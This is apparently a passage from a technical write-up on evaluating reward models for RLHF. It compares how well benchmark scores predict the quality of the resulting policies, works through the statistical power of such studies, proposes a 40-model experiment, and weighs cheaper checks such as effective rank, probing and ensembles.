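- Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to label preferences, trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO, and collected 12,190 human votes on the policies' answers.
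- Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models with different shares of their labels reversed, and treated each in turn as the gold model for the other nine.
- *RM-Bench* (2024) compares four reward models with policies trained on the same preference data.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences.

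| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation with policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | 0.72 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| *RM-Bench* | 4 | PPO | 0.55 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Probably 6 | PPO | 0.37 |

The 0.72 correlation, calculated from the scores that Malik and colleagues published, depends almost entirely on one reward model. That model was trained on deliberately reversed preferences, scored 6.1 on the benchmark and produced a terrible policy. Without that model, the correlation drops to 0.21.

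Benchmark scores did not help predict policy performance among the nine decent reward models that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts. Their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but all nine policies finished between 59.5 and 60.7 on an average of nine tasks, up from 54.1 before training. The lowest-scoring of the nine had been trained for three epochs at a high learning rate, which lowered its accuracy, yet its policy reached 60.2. The highest-scoring reward model of all 17, at 72.9, came from a different lineage than the policy, and its policy reached only 54.5.

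The smaller studies leave a lot of uncertainty. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics to find the best one. The reported p-value of 0.07 for *RM-Bench* is what 12 independent points would give, which suggests that the calculation counted each of the four reward models three times, once per type of task. Jiang and colleagues warn that randomizing labels, much as Wen and colleagues did, produces an artificial set of models, and that correlations found in it may not hold among ordinary models.

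Two findings could improve a test. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's score in its weakest category predicted human votes better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area. Wen and colleagues found that comparing top-ranked with middling responses was most informative about PPO, while comparing middling with poor responses was most informative about best-of-n sampling.

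### A design with 40 reward models

Two preference datasets, two model sizes, two numbers of epochs and five random seeds give 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 reward models. The number of epochs is worth varying because its effect is hard to guess. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a second epoch raised the benchmark score from 60.0 to 63.5 at one learning rate and lowered it from 55.6 to 52.9 at a higher one. The test could run as follows:

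1. Publish the measures, the exact formulas and the expected direction of each correlation.
2. Train the 40 reward models from the same family of language models as the policy.
3. Compute the measures and the held-out accuracy on familiar kinds of responses.
4. Measure accuracy on new prompts, on responses from new language models, on both together, and on reworded answers.
5. Train a policy against each reward model and have people, or a judge not used in training, grade its answers.
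6. Calculate the correlations overall and within groups that differ in one setting, and report the worst result.
7. Repeat the test, without changing anything, on reward models from another family.

The new responses in step 4 should come from language models unrelated to the reward models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, and Hong and colleagues left the Llama and Qwen families out of their new sources for a similar reason.

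Step 5 takes by far the most compute. Malik and colleagues report 64 GPU-hours per epoch for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, for each PPO run. If all 40 reward models were that large, training them would take 3,840 GPU-hours and training the policies would take 30,720. Best-of-n sampling takes much less compute, but the results above show that it can't replace PPO.

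An easier first step would be to compute effective rank for public reward models that already have benchmark scores. Differences in width, base model and training data would make the results hard to interpret, but finding no correlation between effective rank and benchmark scores within model families would be some evidence against using effective rank as a warning.

### How many models are enough?

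To detect a correlation r with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3

independent models. For r = 0.5 this gives 29, and for r = 0.3 it gives 85. Testing 20 measures instead of one, with a standard correction for multiple tests, raises the number for r = 0.5 to about 53. Reward models that differ only by seed also resemble one another, so 40 of them provide less information than 40 independent ones.

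Errors in measuring the outcome further increase the number of reward models needed. Suppose the models' true accuracies on new responses have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and researchers estimate each accuracy from 300 labeled pairs. Noise in the estimates would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.42, which takes 43 models to detect. Using 2,000 pairs would nearly eliminate this shrinkage.

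The correlation that matters most is the partial correlation, which controls for ordinary held-out accuracy. If x is effective rank, y is accuracy on new responses and z is accuracy on familiar ones, it is

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose effective rank has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy on new responses and 0.6 with accuracy on familiar ones, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.8. After controlling for accuracy on familiar responses, the partial correlation between rank and accuracy on new ones is only 0.04. Rank would look useful on its own but add almost nothing to what a developer could predict from accuracy on familiar responses. Researchers should also control for the variance of the rewards, which requires no extra computation and may explain a low effective rank.

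### What an alarm would be worth

A developer has to decide whether to use a reward model, so the test should include a threshold chosen in advance. Suppose 10 of the 40 reward models fail, and the threshold flags 8 of them along with 6 that do not fail. Then 8 of the 14 warnings, or 57%, are correct, and 2 of the 26 unflagged models fail.

The share of alarms that are correct, 57% here, depends on how common failure is. If only 5% of a developer's reward models were bad and the threshold had the same detection and false-alarm rates, 17% of alarms would be correct. The detection rate is also uncertain, since catching 8 of 10 bad models is consistent with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

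### Cheaper and better-tested rivals

| Check | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on new responses | A few hundred labeled pairs |
| Rewording tests | Questions with known answers, and a language model to rewrite them |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several reward models |
| Probing benchmark | Thousands of labeled examples per quality |
| Effective rank | Thousands of unlabeled responses |

The hardest alternative for a spectral measure to beat is measuring accuracy directly on labeled pairs from the new distribution. With 300 such pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/300), or 2.6 percentage points. If the reward models' true accuracies again have a standard deviation of 4 points, the measured accuracies have a correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. A spectral measure with a correlation of 0.5 would be only as informative as about 44 labeled pairs. If the models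 were closer together in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2 points, it would be as informative as about 175 pairs.

Rewording tests catch the biases that someone thinks to test for. Fein and colleagues, for example, compared hedged answers with flatly stated ones and found that hedging the correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6% across the five reward models they tested. They also used a language model to lengthen correct math answers from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model gave the longer versions higher scores, while several newer ones penalized them so much that a short wrong answer sometimes scored higher.

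Ensembles use disagreement between reward models as a sign of uncertainty. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes them as a common way to limit overoptimization, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests them in the gold-model setup that Gao and colleagues introduced. Ensembles need no labels beyond the original training data, but each extra 8-billion-parameter member would take about 64 GPU-hours per epoch. Members trained on the same data can also share a bias and agree on the wrong answer. The 40-model design would test this alternative without training more models, because the five seeds for each combination of settings already form an ensemble.

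Probing is the alternative most similar to a spectral measure, since it also examines hidden states. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze each reward model and trained a classifier on its hidden states to recognize six qualities, such as harmlessness and correctness. They report that the probing results correlated strongly with the quality of policies trained with PPO. Each quality required about 9,800 to 14,700 labeled training examples, though a developer can reuse these for every reward model.

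Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% at telling basic answers from expert ones, which could happen if the classifiers gave every answer the more common label. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reward model, averaged 75.2% across the six qualities, compared with 77.9% and 79.6% for two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. Much of what the classifiers detect therefore seems to come from earlier training. They can also use information that the reward head does not use.

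*PoEM* (2026) instead predicts the policy itself. If a new reward is a weighted sum of rewards that developers have already trained policies on, the best policy for it combines those policies' log-probabilities. The method estimates the weights from sampled responses, without further reinforcement learning, and the paper reports that it often works approximately even when the new reward is not such a sum. A developer could grade the predicted policy's answers before running PPO. The method requires a collection of existing policies, and developers would still need to show that it accurately predicts policies that exploit errors in a reward model.

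Measuring effective rank instead of scoring labeled pairs saves labels but takes more forward passes (runs of the reward model on a response). Scoring 300 labeled pairs takes 600 forward passes. A stable estimate of effective rank for a model with 4,096 dimensions takes about 20,000, at five responses per dimension. That is still much less compute than a PPO run uses.
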